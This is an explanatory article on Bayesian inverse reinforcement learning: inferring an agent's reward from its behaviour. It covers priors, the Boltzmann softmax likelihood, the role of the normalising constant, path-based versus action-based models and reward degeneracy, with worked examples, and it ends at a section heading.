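# Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning: the posterior over reward functions and the expert-optimality parameter

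## Background: inferring a goal from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring what an agent is trying to achieve from a record of what it does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies a reward, which is a number for each situation or action, and a program learns by trial and error to collect as much of it as it can. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning is one family of methods for inferring an unknown reward from observed behaviour. These methods treat each action as evidence about the reward and output a probability distribution over the rewards the agent might be pursuing.

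The computer scientist Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998. Ng and Russell gave the first algorithms for it in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), and Ramachandran and Amir recast it in terms of probability in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007). Economists had worked on much the same question since the 1980s under the name dynamic discrete choice, largely to predict how people would respond to a change in policy. Rawat and Rust survey both fields in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and conclude that the two reached similar mathematics from independent starting points.

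### Markov decision processes

Most of this work describes the agent's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has four parts:

- a set of states $S$, the situations the agent can be in;
- a set of actions $A$;
- transition probabilities $T(s, a, s')$, the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$;
- a discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, which sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay.

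The word "Markov" marks the assumption that the next state depends on the current state and action and on nothing earlier.

Many authors list the reward function $R$ as a fifth part of the MDP. Ramachandran and Amir leave it out, which suits the inverse problem because the observer doesn't know $R$. They also define rewards on states alone, arguing that behaviour usually carries little information about the worth of individual actions and that a richer reward would overfit. Rawat and Rust define rewards on state-action pairs, $R(s, a)$. This form also covers state-only rewards, which assign the same number to every action in a state.

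A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions. It assigns to each state either one action or a probability for each action. An agent that follows a policy collects a stream of rewards, and the discounted return is their sum, with each reward multiplied by $\gamma$ once for every step of delay. Chance enters through the transitions, so the quantity of interest is the expected return, known as the value of the policy:

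$$V^\pi(s, R) = E\left[R(s_0, a_0) + \gamma R(s_1, a_1) + \gamma^2 R(s_2, a_2) + \dots \mid s_0 = s, \pi\right]$$

An optimal policy has the highest value attainable from every state, and $V^*(s, R)$ denotes that highest value.

To compare actions, one needs a value for each of them. The optimal action value $Q^*(s, a, R)$ is the expected discounted reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally from then on. It satisfies the Bellman equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

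$$Q^*(s, a, R) = R(s, a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s, a, s') \max_{a'} Q^*(s', a', R)$$

The first term is the reward for the current step. The sum runs over the possible next states and takes the value of the best action in each. $V^*(s, R)$ is the largest $Q^*(s, a, R)$ in state $s$, and an optimal policy picks an action that attains it.

Suppose that $\gamma = 0.9$ and that an agent indoors can stay there and receive a reward of 1 at every step, while an agent outdoors receives nothing and can either go in or wait. Being indoors is worth $V = 1 + 0.9V$, which gives $V = 10$. Going in from outdoors is worth $0 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9$. Waiting for one step and then going in is worth $0 + 0.9 \times 9 = 8.1$. Waiting is worth only 0.9 less than going in because $Q^*$ measures the value of taking an action once and then acting optimally. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning gets its information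 about the reward from such gaps, which can be small even when the right action is obvious, as it is here.

The Bellman equation has $Q^*$ on both sides, but because $\gamma$ is below 1, exactly one function solves it. One way to find that function is to start from any guess, put it into the right-hand side, and repeat with the result. Each round multiplies the error by at most $\gamma$, so the procedure is slow when $\gamma$ is close to 1. Speed matters more here than in ordinary planning because, as Rawat and Rust note, inference requires solving the MDP repeatedly while searching for a reward whose implied behaviour fits the observed behaviour.

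### The inverse problem

In Russell's version of the problem, which Ramachandran and Amir restate, the observer has measurements of an agent's behaviour over time and in varied circumstances, measurements of its sensory inputs, and a model of its environment. The task is to find the reward function that the agent is optimising. In an MDP, the observer knows the states, actions, transition probabilities and discount factor, watches the agent act, and has to infer $R$. Researchers call the observed agent the expert and the observer the learner, whether or not the agent is especially skilled.

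The learner may see all or only part of the expert's policy. Ng and Russell first assumed that the learner knows the entire policy, and gave one algorithm for a finite table of states and another for large or infinite state spaces, where the reward is a weighted sum of features. Their third algorithm needs only a finite set of observed trajectories, which they considered the more realistic case. For example, Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a learner merging a car into a crowded motorway, which would benefit from knowing what the surrounding drivers care about. Researchers have recordings of real cars on entry ramps, but no table of what a driver would do in every situation. These recordings are the demonstrations, a list of state-action pairs $D = \{(s_1, a_1), \dots, (s_k, a_k)\}$.

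Ng and Russell assumed the behaviour was optimal and asked which reward functions would make it so. The answer is rarely unique. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) states that infinitely many reward functions may be consistent with a given policy. Some of them, such as a reward of zero everywhere, are consistent with any behaviour.

### Two uses for an inferred reward

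Sometimes researchers want to know the reward itself. Ramachandran and Amir call estimating it reward learning. Their examples include models of human and animal learning, the elicitation of preferences in economics, and poker programs that play better after estimating an opponent's attitude to money or preference for certain hands. Rawat and Rust describe an example from tax policy. Denmark has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world, and the rate has varied so little that past data could not show directly what a lower one would do. Gillingham and colleagues estimated Danish car owners' preferences from their behaviour under the high tax, then computed how people with those preferences would behave under other taxes. They found that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher one on fuel could leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue from cars and cut carbon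 dioxide emissions. The claim about welfare requires an estimate of what people value, which a summary of past purchases would not provide.

*The Alignment Auditor* (2025) applies the idea to large language models. It treats a model's completions as demonstrations and infers a distribution over the objective behind them. A wide distribution means that many objectives could explain the same text, which an auditor would want to know before trusting any one of them.

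The other use is apprenticeship learning, in which the learner uses the inferred reward to choose a policy. Arora and Doshi give the best-known early example, a remote-controlled helicopter. Researchers inferred an expert pilot's preferences over 24 features from recorded flights, then used reinforcement learning on the resulting reward to teach the helicopter advanced manoeuvres. Rawat and Rust report work on Google Maps, which they believe is the largest published application. It fitted a reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. Both results show that the inferred reward led to better behaviour, but they don't establish that it captured what the pilot or the travellers cared about.

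An apprentice could also copy the expert's actions without inferring the reward. Ramachandran and Amir accept this but argue that the reward is usually the most compact and transferable description of a task. Arora and Doshi, following Russell, note that if the transitions become noisier, a copied policy may become useless, whereas a learner with the reward can compute a new policy. This argument holds if the learner has the right reward. But Rawat and Rust point out that two rewards that explain the same behaviour equally well in one environment may predict different behaviour in another, so a learner that settled on the wrong one could carry its error into the new environment.

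The two uses also call for different tests of success. For reward learning, Arora and Doshi warn against relying on the distance between the inferred reward and the true one. Multiplying a reward by a positive constant, or adding a constant to it, can make this distance arbitrarily large without changing the optimal policy. Conversely, two rewards that agree almost everywhere can lead to very different behaviour. Counting the states in which the learner's policy matches the expert's is also unreliable, since a single wrong action may ruin the task. They prefer to measure the difference in value between the expert's policy and the learner's under the true reward. This requires knowing the true reward, so it is possible only in experiments where the researcher chose the reward in advance.

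An apprentice judged by a standard of this kind can do well without solving the inverse problem. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives an algorithm whose policy performs nearly as well as the expert's, as measured by the expert's own reward, even though the algorithm may never recover that reward. Someone who wants to know the Danish driver's preferences still has to recover the reward itself.

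### From a single reward to a distribution

Ramachandran and Amir illustrate the ambiguity with a four-state MDP in which the expert's action at state $s_1$ leads back to $s_1$ with probability 0.4 and to $s_2$ or $s_3$ with probability 0.3 each. A high reward at any one of these three states would reasonably explain the same policy. They propose a probability distribution over reward functions because a typical problem contains too little information to identify just one, and a distribution can represent the remaining uncertainty.

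The tool for computing such a distribution is Bayes' rule. In its elementary form the rule deals with a finite list of hypotheses, each with its own probability. A reward can take any value on a continuous scale, so each exact value has probability zero and the rule has to work with densities instead. A density is a curve whose area over a range gives the probability that the unknown lies in that range; its height at a point is not a probability and may exceed 1. With one reward for each of $N$ states, $R$ is a list of $N$ numbers and the density extends over an $N$-dimensional space, but the rule looks the same:

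$$p(R \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid R)\, p(R)}{p(D)}, \qquad p(D) = \int p(D \mid R')\, p(R')\, dR'$$

The prior $p(R)$ describes what the learner believes about the reward before seeing any behaviour. The likelihood $p(D \mid R)$ is the probability of the demonstrations if the expert's reward were $R$. Their product, rescaled so that the total probability is 1, is the posterior $p(R \mid D)$. The goal has not changed since 2007. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states it in the same form, where the learner must supply a prior over rewards and a model that links the expert's policy to the reward.

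The denominator $p(D)$ is an integral over every possible reward function, which is hard to compute. But it does not depend on $R$, so it cancels when the learner compares two candidates. If $R_1$ makes the demonstrations twice as probable as $R_2$ does, and both have the same prior density, then the posterior density at $R_1$ is twice that at $R_2$.

### A person at a junction

A very small example is enough to follow the method through. A person stands at a junction. To the left is a café, which gives a reward of $x$, and to the right a library, which gives a reward of $y$. The reward comes at once and nothing follows from it, so the second term of the Bellman equation vanishes and $Q^*$ equals the reward of the chosen place:

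$$Q^*(\text{junction}, \text{left}, R) = x, \qquad Q^*(\text{junction}, \text{right}, R) = y$$

The whole reward function is the pair $(x, y)$. An observer sees the person go left at the junction three times and right once. What can the observer infer about $x$ and $y$ from these four demonstrations?

If the person never errs and the two rewards stay fixed, both turns are possible only if $x = y$, because the person would always go left if $x$ were larger and always right if $y$ were larger. Oddly, the same conclusion would follow from 99 turns to the left and one to the right. Economists avoid this result by assuming that the person sees something the observer does not, perhaps that the café is crowded today, so a perfectly consistent chooser looks random from outside. Ramachandran and Amir instead allow the expert to make mistakes. Both approaches treat actions as probabilistic.

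We can already use Bayes' rule to learn about the person's habits. Let $\theta$ be the probability of a left turn, the same on each occasion, with a uniform prior between 0 and 1. The likelihood of three left turns and one right turn, in any given order, is $\theta^3(1-\theta)$. Its integral from 0 to 1 is $1/20$, so the posterior density is $20\,\theta^3(1-\theta)$. The density peaks at $3/4$, the observed frequency of left turns, but its mean is $2/3$ because, after only four observations, lower values still have considerable probability. The probability that $\theta$ exceeds one half is about 0.81.

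All of this concerns what the person tends to do, and it would apply equally to a coin, which has no goals. To infer the rewards, the observer needs a prior over the pairs $(x, y)$ and a rule that gives the probability of a left turn for each pair.

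## The model: a prior over rewards and a likelihood for actions

Ramachandran and Amir supply both missing parts. In their model, the expert's reward function comes from a prior the learner knows, and the expert picks actions with probabilities that depend on this reward.

### What the model assumes about the expert

Ramachandran and Amir don't specify how the expert arrived at its policy, but they assume that it is trying to maximise its total reward. This rules out an expert that sometimes acts at random to explore. They also assume that the policy is stationary, so the expert's choice in a state doesn't depend on the time or on what it did and saw before. A person who goes to the library today because they went to the café yesterday would violate this assumption, unless the state records yesterday's visit. An agent that has finished learning a policy by reinforcement learning would meet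 both assumptions.

From stationarity they derive a rule for combining observations, which is to multiply their probabilities:

$$p(D \mid R) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} p\big((s_i, a_i) \mid R\big)$$

This can't be literally true of the states, because each state depends on the previous state and action. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, include the transition probabilities in the likelihood and show why they can be left out. They don't depend on $R$, so they cancel from the numerator and denominator of Bayes' rule, leaving the probability of each action given the state in which the expert took it. A learner can therefore use a recording with gaps. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that it can even use state-action pairs that don't follow one another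 at all.

An observer can treat the actions as independent and multiply their probabilities only if the reward alone fixes the probability of each action. Then, once the reward is known, the first visit to the junction gives no further information about the second. A stationary policy does not guarantee this. Suppose the person at the junction wrongly believes the café has closed, and so turns right every time. The policy is stationary, but the four right turns have a single cause, and an observer who multiplies four probabilities counts one mistake as four pieces of evidence. Ramachandran and Amir's likelihood meets the condition by construction, but real experts may not.

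### From action values to a posterior

An expert who maximises reward picks the action with the highest $Q^*$ in each state. Ramachandran and Amir reason that the larger $Q^*(s, a, R)$ is, the more likely the expert is to choose $a$, and that the effect should be stronger the more the learner trusts the expert's ability to choose well. They express this with an exponential:

$$p\big((s_i, a_i) \mid R\big) = \frac{1}{Z_i} \exp\big(\alpha\, Q^*(s_i, a_i, R)\big)$$

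The optimality parameter $\alpha$ stands for the learner's confidence in the expert, and $Z_i$ is the normalising constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The stated reasons for choosing an exponential are only that it satisfies the assumptions and is easy to reason with. Physicists use the same form for the probability that a system has a given energy at a given temperature, which is why most authors call this the Boltzmann likelihood.

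If two actions in the same state differ in value by some gap, the formula gives odds of $\exp(\alpha \times \text{gap})$ to 1 for choosing the better one over the other. The agent standing outdoors in the earlier example could go in, worth 9, or wait, worth 8.1. With $\alpha = 1$, the odds of going in are $e^{0.9}$ to 1, or about 2.5 to 1, so under the model the agent goes in 71 per cent of the time.

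Multiplying over the demonstrations adds up the exponents, and Bayes' rule then gives the posterior:

$$p(R \mid D) = \frac{1}{Z'} \exp\Big(\alpha \sum_{i=1}^{k} Q^*(s_i, a_i, R)\Big)\, p(R)$$

$Z'$ combines the $Z_i$ and the denominator $p(D)$. The posterior density is high for rewards that are plausible under the prior and give the expert's actions high values.

There is some evidence that people choose roughly this way. Brown and Niekum cite studies in which the exponential form predicted human actions and supported accurate learning from human demonstrations. Ramachandran and Amir tested their method on simulated experts that did not choose actions by the formula. One learned its policy by Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and stopped somewhat short of the optimum. Another maximised its reward over a limited number of future steps. On random MDPs with between 10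 and 1,000 states, the Bayesian method came closer to the true rewards than Ng and Russell's algorithm, and its policies lost less value. The true rewards came from a Gaussian distribution, while the learner's prior was uniform. The method therefore tolerated both a wrong prior and a wrong likelihood in these tests.

### What the priors claim about the world

Under most of Ramachandran and Amir's priors, the reward of each state is an independent draw from the same distribution, so that $p(R) = \prod_s p(R(s))$. They justify this by the principle of maximum entropy, which recommends the distribution that adds the least information to what one already knows. Independence is still a substantive assumption, because a learner that discovers a high reward in one square of a grid won't raise its estimate of the reward in the next square.

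For a learner with no opinion about the rewards, they suggest a uniform distribution between $-R_{max}$ and $R_{max}$ or, to avoid naming a bound, a flat prior over all real numbers, which isn't a proper probability distribution. The uniform prior still carries assumptions. With 100 states, the average reward has a standard deviation of less than $0.06\,R_{max}$, so the learner is almost certain in advance that good and bad states balance out. The bound also limits the behavior the model can explain. At the junction, if $x$ and $y$ lie between −1 and 1 and $\alpha = 1$, the café can be better than the library by at most 2, and the probability of a left turn can't exceed 0.88. No reward function within those bounds would fit a person who went left 99 times in 100.

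In many problems most states have negligible rewards, and here Ramachandran and Amir prefer a Gaussian or a Laplace distribution centred on zero:

$$p_{Gauss}(r) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma} e^{-r^2 / 2\sigma^2}, \qquad p_{Laplace}(r) = \frac{1}{2b} e^{-|r|/b}$$

(Their printed Laplace density has a stray factor of 2 in the exponent and integrates to 2; this is the standard form.) The two priors differ even when they have the same variance. Under the Laplace, 13 per cent of rewards fall within a tenth of a standard deviation of zero, against 8 per cent under the Gaussian, and rewards more than three standard deviations from zero are about five times as common. The Laplace therefore suits problems where almost all rewards are negligible and a few are large. Both priors can also be centred on values other than zero. Choi and Kim (2011), in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement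 Learning*, describe both distributions as a way to favour rewards close to any specific values.

For planning problems, where a few goal states have high rewards and the rest have low ones, Ramachandran and Amir propose a Beta distribution with peaks at both ends of the range. With $u = r / R_{max}$ and the constant filled in, it is

$$p_{Beta}(r) = \frac{1}{\pi R_{max} \sqrt{u(1-u)}}, \qquad 0 < u < 1$$

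This formula doesn't quite match its purpose. It is symmetric, so the learner expects as many high rewards as low ones. In a maze of 100 squares, about 20 would have rewards in the top tenth of the range. The formula also excludes the negative rewards that they mention. A Beta density proportional to $u^{-0.9}(1-u)^{-0.1}$ would keep both peaks but lower the average reward to a tenth of $R_{max}$, which is closer to what they describe.

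Their last prior gives up independence, and they tried it on adventure games. An agent explores a dungeon, collecting treasure and avoiding guards and traps. A list of yes-or-no features describes each state, some giving the agent's position and others recording facts such as whether it has a key or whether a door is locked. Two states are neighbours if they differ in one feature. Neighbours often have similar rewards, because, for example, the lock on a door makes no difference once the agent is picking up the treasure. To express this they borrowed the Ising model, which physicists use for magnets whose atoms tend to line up with the atoms beside them:

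$$p(R) \propto \exp\Big(-J \sum_{(s, s')} R(s) R(s') - H \sum_s R(s)\Big)$$

The first sum runs over pairs of neighbouring states and the second over all states. $J$ sets how strongly neighbours affect each other, and $H$ shifts all the rewards up or down. With the signs as printed, a positive $J$ favours opposite rewards in neighbouring states, so $J$ has to be negative for neighbours to have similar rewards. The rewards also need a bound, since otherwise the density would grow without limit in some directions.

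Ramachandran and Amir compared the Ising prior with uniform and Gaussian priors on games they generated by filling dungeons with objects from a database of common-sense knowledge. With the Ising prior, the inferred rewards were significantly closer to the true ones. They measured success by this distance, a measure Arora and Doshi warn against, and did not report whether the agent played better.

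Choi and Kim's experiments suggest that this omission could matter. They drew true rewards from a Gaussian distribution on grids of 24 by 24 and 32 by 32 squares, and ran Ramachandran and Amir's method once with a uniform prior and once with the correct Gaussian. On all four problems they reported, the correct prior cut the distance between the estimated and true reward weights to about a quarter of what it was with the uniform prior. But the resulting policy lost less value on only two of the four problems. It lost more on the other two, in one case 2.21 instead of 1.38.

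A Gaussian process prior is a more flexible way to give similar states similar rewards. It treats the rewards of any set of states as jointly Gaussian, with correlations that depend on how alike the states are. In *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, Levine, Popović and Koltun (2011) measure likeness by the distance between feature values. They learn a weight for each feature from the demonstrations, and features with low weights have little effect on the reward. They tested the method on a 32-by-32 grid of coloured objects where the reward was positive only near two particular colours at once, which no weighted sum of features can represent. With 16 or more example paths, it learned rewards that performed as well as the true one, and irrelevant colours did little harm. However, it outputs only the most probable reward, not the whole posterior.

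### The normalising constant

For the action probabilities in a state to add up to 1, the constant in the Boltzmann likelihood has to be the sum of the exponentials over all available actions:

$$Z(s, R) = \sum_{b \in A} \exp\big(\alpha\, Q^*(s, b, R)\big)$$

This sum depends on $R$, so it is a constant only as long as the reward stays fixed. Ramachandran and Amir never write it out. They fold it into $Z'$ together with $p(D)$ and treat $Z'$ as unnecessary, because their algorithm needs only the ratio of the posterior densities at two rewards. The term $p(D)$ does cancel from this ratio, but the sums over actions do not:

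$$\frac{p(R_1 \mid D)}{p(R_2 \mid D)} = \frac{p(R_1)}{p(R_2)} \prod_{i=1}^{k} \frac{\exp(\alpha Q^*(s_i, a_i, R_1))}{\exp(\alpha Q^*(s_i, a_i, R_2))} \cdot \frac{Z(s_i, R_2)}{Z(s_i, R_1)}$$

The proof of Theorem 4, on how fast the sampling algorithm converges, omits the final factor, so it covers only a model without that factor.

Later papers keep the sum. Choi and Kim, Brown and Niekum, and Bajgar and colleagues all write the likelihood as a softmax, which exponentiates each value and divides by the total, and all present it as the 2007 model and not as a correction to it. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* calls it the standard model. The posterior is then

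$$p(R \mid D) \propto p(R) \prod_{i=1}^{k} \frac{\exp\big(\alpha\, Q^*(s_i, a_i, R)\big)}{\sum_{b} \exp\big(\alpha\, Q^*(s_i, b, R)\big)}$$

The junction example shows how much the denominator matters. Suppose the prior is uniform for $x$ and $y$ between −1 and 1, and $\alpha = 1$. Without the denominator, the likelihood of the three visits to the café and one to the library is proportional to $e^{3x + y}$, which splits into a factor for $x$ and a factor for $y$. On this interval a density proportional to $e^{kx}$ has mean $\coth k - 1/k$, so the posterior mean is about 0.67 for the café and 0.31 for the library. The library's estimated reward rises from 0 to 0.31 even though the person chose the café three times out of four, because each visit to a place raises its estimate and visits to the other place don't lower it.

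With the normaliser the likelihood is

$$p(D \mid x, y) = \frac{e^{3x + y}}{(e^x + e^y)^4}$$

Adding the same amount to $x$ and $y$ multiplies the likelihood's numerator and denominator by the same factor, so the likelihood depends only on the difference $x - y$. Replacing $(x, y)$ by $(-y, -x)$ leaves this difference and the prior unchanged, so the two posterior means are equal in size and opposite in sign. They are about 0.22 for the café and −0.22 for the library.

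More data makes the error worse:

| Left turns, right turns | Mean rewards without the normaliser (café, library) | Mean rewards with the full softmax (café, library) |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2 | 0.54, 0.54 | 0, 0 |
| 3, 1 | 0.67, 0.31 | 0.22, −0.22 |
| 30, 10 | 0.97, 0.90 | 0.49, −0.49 |

Without the normaliser, both rewards rise towards the top of the allowed range, and the gap between them shrinks even though the observer has ten times as much evidence of a preference. With the full softmax, the difference $x - y$ converges to $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$ as observations accumulate in a three-to-one ratio. At that value, the model predicts a left turn three times in four. The behaviour gives no information about the common level of the two rewards, which only the prior constrains.

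At the junction, omitting the normaliser changes the size of the inferred rewards more than their order. After three left turns and one right, the probability that the café is the better place is 0.71 without the normaliser and 0.75 with it, so an observer who only wanted the ranking might not notice the mistake. The distortion can be much larger in a problem with many steps. Adding a constant $c$ to the reward of every state adds $c/(1-\gamma)$ to every $Q^*$ without changing the ranking of actions. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 1$, raising all rewards by 0.1 raises every $Q^*$ by 1. Ten demonstrations would make the higher reward function about 22,000 times as probable in the model without a normaliser, while the full softmax would give both reward functions the same likelihood.

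Ignoring the normaliser can also make the learner choose the wrong goal. Hoegerman and Losey (2023), in *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions*, give the example of a robot arm learning how to hold a cup. A person shows it one angle $s$ between 0 (horizontal) and $\pi/2$ (vertical), and the robot considers two possible rewards, which it takes to be equally likely in advance:

$$R_{hor}(s) = -5(s + 1), \qquad R_{ver}(s) = -(\pi/2 - s)$$

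Suppose the person holds the cup exactly horizontally. This is the best angle under $R_{hor}$, with a reward of −5, and the worst under $R_{ver}$, with a reward of about −1.6. A robot that compares the raw exponentials with $\alpha = 1$ therefore gives the horizontal goal a probability of only 0.03. If it first divides each exponential by its integral over all the angles the person could have shown, the probability is 0.95. As $\alpha$ grows, a robot that doesn't normalise becomes certain of the vertical goal whatever the person does.

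*Inverse Reward Design* (2017) describes the normaliser's role as calibration. The paper uses the imperfect reward a designer wrote for a training environment to infer what the designer wanted, so its normaliser ranges over the rewards the designer might have written. As at the junction, raising the return of every trajectory does not increase a candidate reward's likelihood.

Dropping the normaliser does not change the posterior when the normaliser is the same for every candidate reward. For rewards that are weighted sums of features, with a weight vector of fixed length, Hoegerman and Losey find that this can happen when the trajectories' features lie on a sphere centred on zero. The trajectories also need to be spread evenly over the sphere, since otherwise some directions of reward would have more good alternatives than others. Real tasks seldom meet these conditions. A person guiding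 an arm close to the table with the cup upright might produce features near 0, while one holding it high and tilted might produce features near 1, so the two trajectories would be at different distances from the centre.

In a small MDP there is little reason to drop the normaliser, because solving the MDP for a candidate reward yields $Q^*$ for every action in every state, and the normaliser is then a sum of a few exponentials. It is harder to compute when the expert chooses among a continuum of trajectories, as a person guiding a robot arm does. The normaliser is then an integral with no exact solution, and the learner needs a new one for each candidate reward, in addition to the integral over rewards in $p(D)$. Statisticians call such a posterior doubly intractable. Hoegerman and Losey describe two common approximations. One averages $\exp(\alpha \times \text{return})$ over random trajectories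 and becomes accurate as the sample grows. The other uses only the best trajectory's value and becomes accurate as $\alpha$ grows.

### Choosing an action or choosing a whole path

The softmax over $Q^*$ compares each action with the others in the same state. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare whole paths instead. They take the reward to be a weighted sum of features, such as miles of motorway or the number of left turns, and require the learner's average features to match those in the demonstrations. Many distributions over paths would satisfy this requirement. They choose the one with maximum entropy, which commits to nothing beyond the match, and when the transitions are deterministic it has a simple form:

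$$p(\zeta \mid R) = \frac{\exp(R(\zeta))}{\sum_{\zeta'} \exp(R(\zeta'))}$$

Here $R(\zeta)$ is the total reward along the path $\zeta$, and the sum runs over all possible paths. The model has no separate $\alpha$ because scaling the feature weights has the same effect as changing $\alpha$.

They illustrate the difference with three equally good routes from A to B. At A the driver can take either route 3 or a road that later forks into routes 1 and 2. Under the $Q^*$ model both options at A have the same value, so route 3 gets a probability of 50 per cent and routes 1 and 2 get 25 per cent each. The path model gives each route a probability of one third. The $Q^*$ model may give different probabilities for the journey back from B, since the forks come in a different order.

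Ziebart and colleagues call this label bias, a term from work on labelling sequences of text. They consider it a serious fault in an inference method because the best path may not be the most probable. If routes 1 and 2 were each worth 0.5 more than route 3, the $Q^*$ model with $\alpha = 1$ would still make route 3 the most likely route, at 38 per cent against 31 for each of the others. If drivers picked the three routes equally often, a learner using this model would conclude that routes 1 and 2 were better, whereas one using the path model would conclude that all three were equally good.

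Whether this is a fault depends on how the expert decides. The path model fits someone who compares complete routes on a map, while the $Q^*$ model fits someone who decides at each junction. For the second kind of expert, the path model can make odd predictions. If routes 1 and 2 differ only in which side of a traffic island they pass, it still predicts that two thirds of drivers take the road those routes share, only because that road forks.

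Ziebart and colleagues tested both models on GPS records of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles. They represented the road network as a deterministic MDP with over 300,000 states, fitted one set of weights under each likelihood, and predicted the routes of 7,403 other trips from their start and end points. The most likely route under the path model shared 78.8 per cent of its distance with the driver's route, against 77.3 per cent for the $Q^*$ model. The average log probability of the driver's route differed more clearly, at −6.85 under the path model and −7.91 under the $Q^*$ model. If the logarithms are natural, a typical route is nearly three times as probable under the path model. The experiment favours the path model for taxi routes, though only slightly when the goal is a single best guess. It compared likelihoods and not posteriors, since neither model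 came with a distribution over the weights.

When actions have random outcomes, Ziebart and colleagues approximate the path model by multiplying the exponential of each path's reward by the probability of its transitions. They assume that randomness has little effect on behaviour, which is reasonable for roads but not for gambles. Suppose that one action gives a reward of 1 and another gives 0 or 2 on the toss of a coin. Their expected rewards are equal, but the average of $e^0$ and $e^2$ is 4.2 while $e^1$ is only 2.7, so under this approximation the expert gambles 61 per cent of the time. A learner using it would mistake an expert who is indifferent between the two actions for one who dislikes gambling.

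A third version avoids this by comparing actions, as the $Q^*$ model does, while replacing the maximum in the Bellman equation with a smooth counterpart. Levine and colleagues use it with $\alpha = 1$; with a general $\alpha$ it reads

$$Q_{soft}(s, a) = R(s, a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s, a, s')\, V_{soft}(s'), \qquad V_{soft}(s) = \frac{1}{\alpha} \log \sum_{a} \exp\big(\alpha\, Q_{soft}(s, a)\big)$$

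and the probability of an action is proportional to $\exp(\alpha\, Q_{soft}(s, a))$. The coin toss now enters through its expected value, so the expert is indifferent. On the three routes, with no discounting and $\alpha = 1$, the second fork is worth $\log 2$ more than either of the routes leading from it. The odds of taking that road at A are therefore 2 to 1, and each route again gets a third.

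The two action-based versions differ in what the expert expects of its own future choices. With $Q^*$, an expert who errs now plans as if it will never err again. With $Q_{soft}$, the expert expects its later choices to be random but counts that randomness as an advantage. A later choice between rewards of 1 and 0 is worth 1 under $Q^*$ and about 1.31 under $Q_{soft}$, although someone choosing with the model's own probabilities would receive only 0.73 on average. The higher value makes sense for the economists' decision-maker, who will learn something private before choosing and can act on it, but makes less sense for an expert who simply makes mistakes. At the junction, nothing follows the first choice, so all three models give the same likelihood.

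Methods in the maximum-entropy family usually return one reward function. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) contrasts this with Bayesian inference, which gives some probability to every reward that is compatible with the demonstrations and allowed by the prior, but which then worked only in fairly simple environments such as small, discrete MDPs. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* has since reported Bayesian inference from the raw pixels of two Atari games. Returning a single reward is a separate choice from the likelihood. Choi and Kim prove that Ziebart and colleagues' method is equivalent to finding the MAP estimate, the reward with the highest posterior density, under a uniform prior and the path likelihood. One could also combine that likelihood with another prior and keep the whole posterior. Bajgar and colleagues add another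 candidate model of the expert, in which the expert behaves rationally except for occasional deviations.

Choi and Kim's gridworld results let us compare the two likelihoods with everything else held fixed. With the correct Gaussian prior, MAP estimates under the $Q^*$ and path likelihoods were about equally far from the true weights on all six problems. The resulting policies lost similar amounts of value on four problems, but on the two largest, the losses were smaller under the $Q^*$ likelihood (0.77 and 0.87) than under the path likelihood (1.29 and 1.88). The prior affected the estimated weights far more than the choice of likelihood did. On the smallest problem, replacing a uniform prior with the correct Gaussian reduced the distance to the true weights from 4.45 to 0.83 under the $Q^*$ likelihood and from 6.05 to 0.83 under the path likelihood.

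## Degenerate rewards: the classical problem and its Bayesian treatment

The prior has so much influence partly because behaviour carries no information about some aspects of the reward. Ng and Russell encountered this problem in its simplest form, where the expert never errs and the learner knows the whole policy.

### The condition for optimality

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, they begin by characterising every reward function under which a given policy is optimal. Their rewards depend on the state alone. To keep the notation short, rename the actions in each state so that the expert always chooses $a_1$. Let $P_a$ be the matrix of transition probabilities under action $a$, with one row for each state, and write rewards and values as lists with one entry per state. The value of the expert's policy satisfies $V^\pi = R + \gamma P_1 V^\pi$, so

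$$V^\pi = (I - \gamma P_1)^{-1} R$$

Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives the condition from the Bellman equation. The policy is optimal if $a_1$ has the highest action value in every state. All actions in a state earn the same immediate reward, which therefore drops out of the comparison and leaves only the expected value of the next state. This has to be at least as high under $a_1$ as under any other action, so $P_1 V^\pi \ge P_a V^\pi$. Substituting for $V^\pi$ gives

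$$(P_1 - P_a)(I - \gamma P_1)^{-1} R \ge 0 \quad \text{for every } a \ne a_1$$

The inequality applies to each state separately. With $N$ states and $k$ actions there are $N(k-1)$ linear inequalities on $R$.

If the agent from the earlier example has $\gamma = 0.9$ and receives a reward of $x$ indoors and $y$ outdoors, being indoors is worth $10x$, because the agent can only stay there. Being outdoors and going in is worth $y + 9x$. Going in is therefore optimal if $10x \ge y + 9x$, that is, if $x \ge y$, and this inequality is all the learner can infer from the expert's policy.

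Zero reward always satisfies the inequalities, because it makes the left-hand side zero. So does any constant reward, since the rows of $P_1$ and $P_a$ both sum to 1. Choi and Kim extend the inequalities to rewards on state-action pairs and find that constant rewards are still solutions. The sum of any two solutions is also a solution, as is any positive multiple of a solution. Observing more optimal behaviour can add inequalities, but zero reward satisfies those too.

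### The linear program

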